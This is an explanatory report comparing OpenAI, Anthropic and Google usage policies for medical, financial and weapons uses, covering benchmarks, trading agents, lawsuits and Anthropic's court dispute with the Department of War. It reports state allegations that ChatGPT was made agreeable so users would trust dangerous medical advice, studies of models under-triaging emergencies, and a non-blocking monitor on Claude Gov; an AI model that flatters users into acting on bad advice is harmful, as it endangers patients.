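ChatGPT Health does not breach OpenAI's usage policy, because the policy binds OpenAI's customers and not OpenAI. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI meets the standard it sets for them. Suppose a start-up used OpenAI's models to build the same product, and a woman used it to see how her blood tests had changed since last year. Both companies could call this information rather than advice that requires a licence. But if she then asked whether she could stop taking her statin, a direct answer would be tailored medical advice by almost any definition, and the start-up would need a licensed professional to be appropriately involved. OpenAI consulted more than 260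 physicians while developing ChatGPT Health, but none of them would see her question. If consulting physicians during development is enough, OpenAI could say so in the policy.

Anthropic's position is more awkward because its rule is more specific. Claude for Healthcare, also announced in January 2026, includes a partnership with the start-up HealthEx that lets patients ask Claude about their own records, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a deployer whose app interpreted a patient's kidney results would need a qualified reviewer. Anthropic takes a different approach with its own product, which it says "is designed to include contextual disclaimers" and to direct users to health professionals, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Anthropic Launches Claude for Healthcare, Days After ChatGPT Health*.

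Anthropic seems to have noticed the difficulty. One version of its announcement *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* offered "healthcare providers, payers, and consumers" the use of Claude "for medical purposes". In a later version, Anthropic replaced "consumers" in that sentence with health technology companies, and wrote separately of helping individuals "understand and navigate" their health data. The revised text describes a product that explains rather than advises, the distinction the usage policy depends on.

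Google has a separate policy for its open health models, which developers can download and run themselves, including MedGemma, which reads medical text and images. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on tailored advice. It forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine in two places, and it forbids misleading claims of expertise in health. It also prohibits automated decisions in healthcare, without the exception for human supervision in Google's general policy. Read alone, that item would bar a hospital from letting MedGemma sort routine scans, even with a radiologist supervising. However, it appears under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a hospital could argue that it covers only deceptive uses. Google probably intended something between an absolute ban and a rule against fraud alone. In any case, it cannot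 see how a hospital uses a model on the hospital's own servers.

### What the models answer and what patients do with it

Developers once relied on the models themselves to warn people. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025 and checked whether the answers said that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 models to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. For answers about 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the share fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

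The missing disclaimers do not make the answers wrong, and people soon learn to skip a warning that follows every reply about a runny nose. But OpenAI dropped its written requirement to disclose limitations in the same year, so a user of a health app built on its models may now get no warning from either the app or the model.

Accurate answers may not be enough either. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out, then named a condition that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

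Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group on either measure. In the transcripts, participants left out symptoms that mattered, and the models often mentioned the right condition among several others without the participant picking it up.

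All three models date from 2024 and are far behind those people use now. A newer model might do better by asking for the missing symptoms, and one with access to the patient's records depends less on what the patient remembers to type. The trial therefore doesn't show how a patient would fare with ChatGPT Health. But it is a strong reason not to infer the patient's result from the model's score, and the developers publish mostly scores.

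OpenAI's main test is HealthBench. For the first version, in 2025, the company worked with 262 doctors to write 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For example, a reply might earn points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria each reply met.

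A harder version, HealthBench Professional, covers the work of clinicians. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer every task, with web access, no time limit and a specialist matched to each case. The physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Scores have since risen to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, and the equivalent of 66.0 for Claude Fable 5, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, though the two figures may not adjust for reply length in the same way.

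Length matters because a reply earns points for each criterion it meets. This favours a model that covers everything over a doctor who writes four sentences to a colleague, and may partly explain why the doctors did worse. An Anthropic model has the highest of these scores, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own models.

OpenAI extended these gains to free users in May 2026, when it gave them GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the rate of incorrect health statements had fallen by 71 percent in two months. That is good news, but it also means that the rate for free users was more than three times as high in March.

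A test of ChatGPT Health itself was less reassuring. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave the product 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but underestimated the urgency in 52 percent of the emergency cases. For some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, it advised seeing a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours. The test used the early version, before the May upgrade, and the clinicians picked some cases because they were hard. Even so, a patient at home has no way of spotting the mistake in such cases.

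Models have done better when clinicians use them. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits. Some of the clinicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o that checked their notes in the background and alerted them to possible errors. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant than among those who didn't. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the study was large and took place in ordinary clinics with ordinary patients, so it is some of the better evidence for keeping a professional involved.

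Many products on OpenAI's platform have no such professional. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical GPTs in OpenAI's store in January 2026 and examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 most used, the 250 least used and 250 from the middle. They gave each GPT a clinical scenario five times and used automated measures to compare its answers with the correct one. Between 25 and 30 percent of the GPTs scored low on factual accuracy. Neither the number of conversations nor user reviews correlated meaningfully with accuracy.

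The researchers also had a language model score each GPT's name, description and suggested questions against OpenAI's usage policies. They judged 49.8 percent to be in violation, including 54.3 percent of the most popular group and 33.6 percent of the least popular. The researchers derived the cut-off for a violation by statistical clustering, so these percentages are better evidence that violations are common than of the exact rate. One creator had published 690 medical GPTs, and it seems unlikely that a licensed professional was appropriately involved in each.

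### Therapy without a therapist

Within medicine, American states have limited AI most in mental health care. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers the service, and bars chatbots from conducting therapeutic conversations or recommending treatment on their own. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Nevada also bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' data.

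OpenAI's clause covers advice "that requires a license", so what it prohibits depends on these statutes. An app that conducts cognitive behavioural therapy with no clinician breaks the rule in Illinois, which reserves therapy for licensed people. In a state without such a law, the same app has a better argument that it complies. Anthropic includes mental health in its medical category, so its review requirement applies wherever the patient lives.

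Neither the statutes nor the policies deal well with the most common case, in which someone tells a general chatbot how they feel. The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and ChatGPT makes no such claim. The response they get depends on how OpenAI trained the model.

California instead regulates what clinics tell patients. Its Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics that send patients AI-written messages about their health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and approved the message. The law requires clinics to give the kind of warning that Sharma and colleagues found disappearing from the models, but it does not help patients who consult a chatbot directly.

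### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or harm others. They also allege that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable so that users would trust it. If so, the medical claim is more serious, because people are more likely to act on bad advice from something they regard as a friend.

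The suits rest on consumer protection law, so the states have to show that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, not that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are asking for civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works.

OpenAI's reply, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes at length, is mostly about young people. The company pointed to "industry-leading age-specific protections", said that "no system can be perfect" and offered to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Parental controls address some of the allegations, but not the claim that ChatGPT gives adults dangerous medical advice. Fortune's report adds that every incident in the complaints may predate August 2026, when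 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

OpenAI will presumably cite its terms, in which it has long told users not to treat ChatGPT as a doctor. The states can point to the company's marketing, including a product through which it invites people to upload their blood tests. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the states win, disclaimers will protect every developer that uses them much less.

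### People who have no doctor

The first argument for strict limits is that a patient usually can't tell a good medical answer from a fluent bad one. Someone with ketoacidosis who is told to wait two days may not discover the mistake until they are in intensive care. A licensed doctor has insurance, a professional regulator and a duty of care, which give an injured patient ways to seek redress. AI developers' terms disclaim that kind of responsibility, and the user bears most of the risk.

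But many people who ask a chatbot can't see a doctor when they need to, because the clinic is closed, the appointment is months away, or they can't pay. Sacra's *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats* cites a finding by OpenAI that many health conversations take place outside clinic hours. If a professional had to review every answer, these people would get no answer or have to rely on a search engine. Roberts made the same point about law when he predicted that OpenAI's clause would hurt people who represent themselves in court.

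The trial by Bean and colleagues bears on this argument because its control group had to manage without a chatbot and did no worse than the participants who had one. This suggests that withholding the chatbots of 2024 would have done patients little harm, at least when they were deciding how urgent a problem was. The most important thing to find out is whether the same holds for the much better models of late 2026. That needs another randomised trial with ordinary people rather than another benchmark.

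The policies may draw their line in the wrong place. They treat general information as safe and tailored advice as dangerous, but tailoring often makes an answer safer. For example, any deployer may state that ibuprofen relieves back pain without involving a professional, because this is general information. It is bad advice for a man with kidney disease, but a product can warn him only if it has information about his condition. It might be better to classify questions by the consequences of a wrong answer. A doctor has plenty of time to correct a mistaken explanation of a cholesterol result, but not mistaken advice that chest pain can wait until Monday.

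OpenAI's current wording is a compromise that works oddly for the people with the least access to care. An uninsured man may ask ChatGPT about his chest pain with no professional involved. But a charity that wants to build him a free symptom checker on the same model, with better questions and a list of local clinics, must first find a licensed professional.

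## Financial advice and decisions about people's money

A chatbot can now buy a fund that it recommends, whereas patients must still take a recommended drug themselves. Developers' policies treat three financial uses differently: explaining how money and investments work, recommending a step to a particular person, and making a decision about a person, such as whether to lend to them. Decisions on credit and insurance mostly concern banks and insurers, which need the human review or supervision described earlier. The distinction between explaining and recommending affects anyone who builds an app to help people with their savings.

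### Where explanation becomes advice

Anthropic requires review and disclosure for "a personalized recommendation to buy, sell, hold, or allocate among specific investment products", and lists securities, funds, digital assets and annuities as examples. The same entry covers personal tax advice and tax returns.

The investment part of this rule covers only personalised recommendations of specific products. A newsletter that tells every reader to buy Apple shares isn't personalised. Advising a woman of 60 to hold fewer shares and more bonds is, but it arguably concerns no specific product. The rule also leaves out some of the largest financial decisions people make. An app built on Claude could apparently recommend a particular 30-year mortgage to a couple without a reviewer, because a mortgage isn't an investment product and Anthropic's entry on credit covers lenders' decisions, not advice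 to borrowers.

OpenAI's clause on licensed advice no longer mentions finance or any other field. The false reports of a ban in 2025 also covered financial advice, according to PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*, though the clause then gave only law and medicine as examples. The current clause applies to financial advice wherever the law requires a licence to give it, so a deployer has to know the law of each country it serves.

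Google has no rule on personalised financial advice. It forbids facilitating misleading claims of financial expertise, but only where the aim is to deceive.

### Which financial advice needs a licence

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or on buying and selling them. Such a firm normally has to register with a state or with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The act exempts genuine publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court held that this exemption covered newsletters that did not tailor their advice to individual subscribers. A chatbot that gives everyone the same list of cheap funds resembles a newsletter, but one that reads a subscriber's bank balance and picks a fund for her looks much more like an adviser.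 Advisory firms register rather than obtain a "license", but OpenAI presumably means any legal authorisation of this kind.

EU law uses a similar test. Under the MiFID II directive, investment advice is a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments, and a firm that provides it professionally needs authorisation. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. British law has much the same origin, but in April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced an intermediate category called targeted support. An authorised firm may now suggest a product to a group of customers with something in common, such as a lot of uninvested cash, without the full assessment required for individual advice.

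OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules can differ widely on tax advice. American federal law lets almost anyone prepare tax returns for payment once they have an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service, and only a few states require more. OpenAI's clause therefore has little effect on a tax app in most of the country, while Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer everywhere. But in Britain, advising someone on a particular mortgage is a regulated activity, so OpenAI's clause should cover an app that does this, while Anthropic's list seems not to.

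### From a question to a purchase

Suppose a start-up builds a savings app on a language model, and a 35-year-old American uses it. She first asks how index funds work. All three policies let the app answer, and Anthropic lists "how investing works" as an example of general information. If the start-up uses Claude, it only has to tell her that she is talking to an AI, as every consumer chatbot must.

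She then says that she has $20,000 and plans to retire in thirty years, and asks which fund to buy. If the app names one, the start-up has given her a personalised recommendation. If the app uses Claude, a qualified person must review the answer before she sees it, and the start-up must tell her that AI produced it. If it uses an OpenAI model, a licensed professional must be appropriately involved, but might never see her question. If it uses a Google model, no rule on advice applies, but the start-up would break Google's general ban on violating the law if it gave the advice without a required registration.

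All of these duties fall on the start-up. If she had asked ChatGPT directly, OpenAI's clause would not have applied to her. Anthropic's policy is less clear about someone who asks Claude in Anthropic's own app, because she is a "user" and the policy doesn't expressly exempt people who seek advice for themselves. But Anthropic presumably doesn't intend the absurd result that she must hire an adviser before reading the answer to her own question.

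Finally, she tells the app's agent to put the $20,000 into the fund. Anthropic exempts "carrying out a decision a person has already made", so nobody has to review the purchase. The start-up must still ensure that its agent's actions comply with the policy. But if nobody reviewed the earlier recommendation, the start-up broke the rule when it showed her the answer, whether or not she bought anything.

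OpenAI treats the purchase more strictly than Anthropic does. It requires human review of transactions that materially affect a person's interests, and it lists "financial activities and credit" among the sensitive areas. For most people $20,000 would be material. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review, so her own tap on a confirmation screen may be enough. Google's rule on automated decisions does not seem to apply, because she made the decision herself.

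The answer changes if she tells the agent to invest $500 a month in whatever looks best. The model then chooses a fund each month instead of carrying out a decision she has made. A start-up using Claude would need a qualified person to review every choice before the agent bought anything.

### Agents that trade

Several American brokers released products of this kind in 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public began introducing its agents on 31 March, Robinhood let customers connect their own on 27 May, and Coinbase and SoFi followed in June. At the end of September, Robinhood offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models and give instructions in plain English. They can, for example, order $200 of Ford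 stock or set up a "Loop", which can trade when certain conditions are met or search for opportunities overnight.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Ford order needs no reviewer because it carries out the customer's own decision. A Loop that buys whenever a share falls below $10 needs none either, because it applies a fixed rule. The overnight search does need one, because the model chooses what to buy. Robinhood gives each agent a separate account, lets customers limit how much it can trade at a time, and offers an optional confirmation step. A customer who confirms each trade may satisfy OpenAI's rule. But Anthropic requires a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output, and many of Robinhood's customers would not qualify.

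Anyone would find it difficult to review transactions at the speed these agents work. Robinhood told Roberts that customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts through the earlier, more technical tool, and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced most of the activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day. At that rate, capping the size of trades is more practical than approving each one, but caps limit a customer's losses without ensuring that any particular trade is sensible.

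Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on their suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak, since few people let a friend trade in their account unsupervised. Finder reports that Robinhood also described the agents that customers connected themselves as third-party tools that it did not control, supervise or audit. Robinhood would find it harder to say this of agents that it hosts and that run on models it has selected.

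### Agents that pay

OpenAI has been more cautious with payments. In June 2026 it announced a plan with Visa that would let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals, while Visa handled fraud, disputed charges and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, for American subscribers to the Pro plan. In the procedure Steele (2026) describes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the agent assembles the purchase, then the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint. The agent pays with a token and never receives the card details.

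OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises this security check for every purchase. That is stricter than the usage policy, since a small purchase such as a $12 phone case is not a high-stakes transaction. But Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. A person would then approve a budget rather than each payment. OpenAI's usage policy does not specify whether approving a budget counts as human review when one of the payments is large.

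Mistakes by a shopping agent are also easier to correct than mistakes by a trading agent. A cardholder can dispute a charge for shoes that never arrived, but has no such remedy for a fund that loses a third of its value.

### Gambling and advertising

OpenAI prohibits using its services for real-money gambling, both by people placing bets and by companies building betting tools. Anthropic and Google do not mention gambling in their policies, so they do not prohibit lawful betting as such. OpenAI's ban clearly covers an agent that bets $50 on a football match through a bookmaker. But because OpenAI does not define gambling, it is unclear whether the ban also covers an agent that buys a $50 contract on the same match from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. The operators of these markets call the contracts financial derivatives, while several American states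 regard them as gambling.

Most legal systems already recognise gambling as a category, whereas OpenAI would have to define reckless investing in order to forbid it. The distinction between the two can still look arbitrary, because the policy allows a customer to use an OpenAI model to trade stock options that expire the same afternoon, and the customer may well lose money faster than at roulette.

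OpenAI's *Ad policies* similarly list gambling among the restricted or disallowed categories for ads in ChatGPT, and they allow financial services to advertise on a limited basis with OpenAI's prior approval. Allowing financial ads could create a conflict of interest if a user who wants help choosing a credit card also sees a card issuer's ad.

### ChatGPT's finance product and tests of the advice

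On 15 May 2026, OpenAI introduced a personal finance feature that lets American ChatGPT subscribers connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions (OpenAI, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot see full account numbers or make changes. Subscribers to the Pro plan got the feature first, and those on the cheaper Plus plan got it in June. Hale's *OpenAI is launching special ChatGPT tools for bankers and financial services workers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also announced a version of ChatGPT for bankers and other professionals.

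In OpenAI's demonstration, someone earning $110,000 asks for help saving more. ChatGPT examines three months of spending, suggests caps such as $450 a month for dining, and estimates savings of about $705 a month. This advice is tailored, but budgeting advice like this doesn't require a licence, so a start-up could offer it under OpenAI's clause. OpenAI's plans with the software company Intuit go further and would let users move from a credit card recommendation to an application, or from a question about selling shares to a tax estimate and an appointment with a human tax expert.

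OpenAI tested the feature on its own benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. More than 50 finance professionals helped develop and grade the benchmark, and the score combines their ratings of the answers with a measure of accuracy. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. OpenAI gave no score for human advisers. The score is not the percentage of answers that were right, and it doesn't measure how often the model makes an expensive mistake.

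Independent tests from 2025 found errors of that kind. *TaxCalcBench*, by the software company Column Tax, gave models all the information needed for 51 simplified federal tax returns. The best model completed fewer than a third correctly. The British consumer group Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out that the allowance was £20,000.

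Current models are much stronger, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to their failure rate. The Which? question remains a good test because it includes the customer's own mistake. Professionals who write clear benchmark tasks may leave out the misunderstandings that ordinary savers have.

### What regulators have done

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to the firms they already supervise. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said the same year that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI tools. In October 2026 the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI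 Guidance* (2026).

The SEC has also brought cases over AI, though not over bad advice from a chatbot. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

None of this settles the position of a company that supplies the model but is neither a broker nor a registered adviser. On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading agents. According to Finder, they asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also warned that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades and amplify market swings. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers". The members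 urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which the agency withdrew in 2025.

### Whom the disclaimers protect

OpenAI says that its finance feature is "not a replacement for professional financial advice", but it also promotes guidance that becomes "more personal and complete" as users connect more accounts. Critics see such disclaimers mainly as protection for the company. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed about legal advice, explained that a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract to give advice. A company that denies giving advice makes such a claim harder to bring, and the same denial would help the maker of a financial chatbot. Robinhood states more bluntly in its disclosures that customers assume all the risk of an agent's trades.

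Disclaimers have a legitimate purpose. The lawyer Brenda Leong told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their financial adviser, and a disclaimer reminds them of this. Someone who takes the warning seriously may check a fund's fees before buying it. If developers were liable for every poor suggestion, they might stop their products from answering financial questions, and a person with $3,000 in savings would struggle to find a human adviser willing to take them on.

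The legal protection from a disclaimer also has limits. Whether a service counts as an investment adviser depends on what it does, not on what its terms call it, and the Investment Advisers Act voids any contract term in which a client waives the act's protections. A disclaimer therefore protects the developer least when the law considers the service an adviser. Restrictions built into the product protect the user more than a warning does. For example, ChatGPT can't empty a connected bank account through its finance feature because OpenAI didn't let it move money.

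## Weapons and lethal force

Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit ordinary customers from using their products to work on weapons, even if a human supervises every step. The rules described so far are less strict, because review by a qualified person can make an AI diagnosis or loan decision acceptable. The companies make exceptions to the weapons rule only for governments, in contracts that the public rarely sees. In 2026 a dispute over one of these contracts went to court, and the court record shows how far an exception can depart from the published rule.

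### The published rules

Anthropic bans using Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, or any other system "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". A separate item bans using it to develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Anthropic also forbids using Claude to mount weapons on drones or vehicles, or for any work on biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

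Only the item on acquiring and selling weapons is limited to illegal conduct. A licensed gun shop can therefore use Claude to manage its stock, but a licensed manufacturer can't use it to redesign a trigger. The manufacturer can still use Claude for payroll, because Anthropic doesn't exclude entire industries.

Anthropic places one military restriction in its section on surveillance, which lists "battlefield management" among the forbidden ways of tracking people without their consent. Enemy soldiers do not consent to being tracked, so software that maps their positions seems to break this rule even if it does not fire weapons.

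OpenAI's much shorter rule bans developing and using weapons but does not mention targeting or fire control. The October 2025 version also named procurement and conventional weapons. Suppose a defence contractor wants a program that sorts satellite images by how likely they are to show a tank. Anthropic's policy forbids this if the images feed into targeting. Under OpenAI's policy, the contractor could argue that sorting images is intelligence work rather than weapons development, but it would then need the approval OpenAI requires for any national security use.

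Google's general policy has no clause on developing weapons. Its bans on illegal activity and on inciting violence would cover someone building a pipe bomb, but not a licensed arms company designing an artillery shell.

The exceptions for governments are broad. Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It doesn't exclude any prohibition from this tailoring, so on a literal reading it could lift the whole weapons ban for an army it trusted. OpenAI's policy leaves open whether approval for national security work can also override the weapons ban. It seems that it can in practice, because OpenAI has since published principles under which it will consider helping with targeting.

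### How the bans on military use ended

Before January 2024, OpenAI banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It then deleted the second phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. OpenAI told reporters that the old wording had left it unclear whether the company could work on projects such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change also allowed a lot of ordinary military work, such as using ChatGPT to draft an army training manual.

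In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms company, to improve defences against hostile drones. OpenAI said this was consistent with its policies because the systems were not designed to harm people. It has since stopped treating defensive purposes as the limit of what it allows.

In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. On 4 February 2025, it removed that promise from its AI principles, together with one about surveillance. Its executives pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. The promise limited what Google would build, not what customers could do with its products, so it was never part of a usage policy. Removing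 it freed Google to compete for weapons contracts but did not change the rules for customers using Gemini.

Anthropic has loosened its rules as well. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design weapons or carry out malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for the US military permitted offensive cyber operations.

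### Weapons built on commercial models

Some people have tried to build weapons with these models without asking for an exception. In January 2025 an engineer who posts as STS 3D published videos of a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired when he gave spoken orders to ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off his access and said that it had identified the violation itself. Blocking him was easy because every command to the rifle passed through OpenAI's servers and he had put the videos online. OpenAI might not have detected an engineer who kept the project private and told the model that the device was a camera mount.

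In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Meta's downloadable Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it couldn't withdraw a model that others had already downloaded. A few days later Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so the ban now applied mainly to foreign armies.

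Anthropic could see just as little of what the US military did with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the military usage policy as a "purely contractual limit". The military used a version called Claude Gov, in which a monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If an officer had used Claude Gov to pick targets for an autonomous drone, Anthropic would probably have learned of it through news reports.

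### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War that September, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time Anthropic's terms for the department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody in the department identified these bans as a security risk.

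In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human involvement. By then, its detailed public ban on targeting and fire control was no longer at issue for this customer.

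Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". Better models would make this problem worse, because an agency can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans and until recently lacked the staff to read most of it.

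Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is indispensable.

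Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted, but he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

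### The designation in court

Congress created the power to designate supply chain risks because it feared sabotage of military computer systems. Under the statute Hegseth first cited, the danger must come from an adversary who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or undermine it in some other way. Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

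The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them for an exception to a red line. If commanders really had to call Anthropic for an exception during an attack, that would be a serious defect in a military product.

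In California, Judge Rita Lin found little support for the fear of sabotage. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it. The government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and was relying mainly on a loss of trust. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation. It said "we are very close here" on contract language, which people do not usually write to a suspected saboteur.

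On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she set aside the designation under the first law, the order to contractors, and other agencies' steps to carry out the president's ban. She accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

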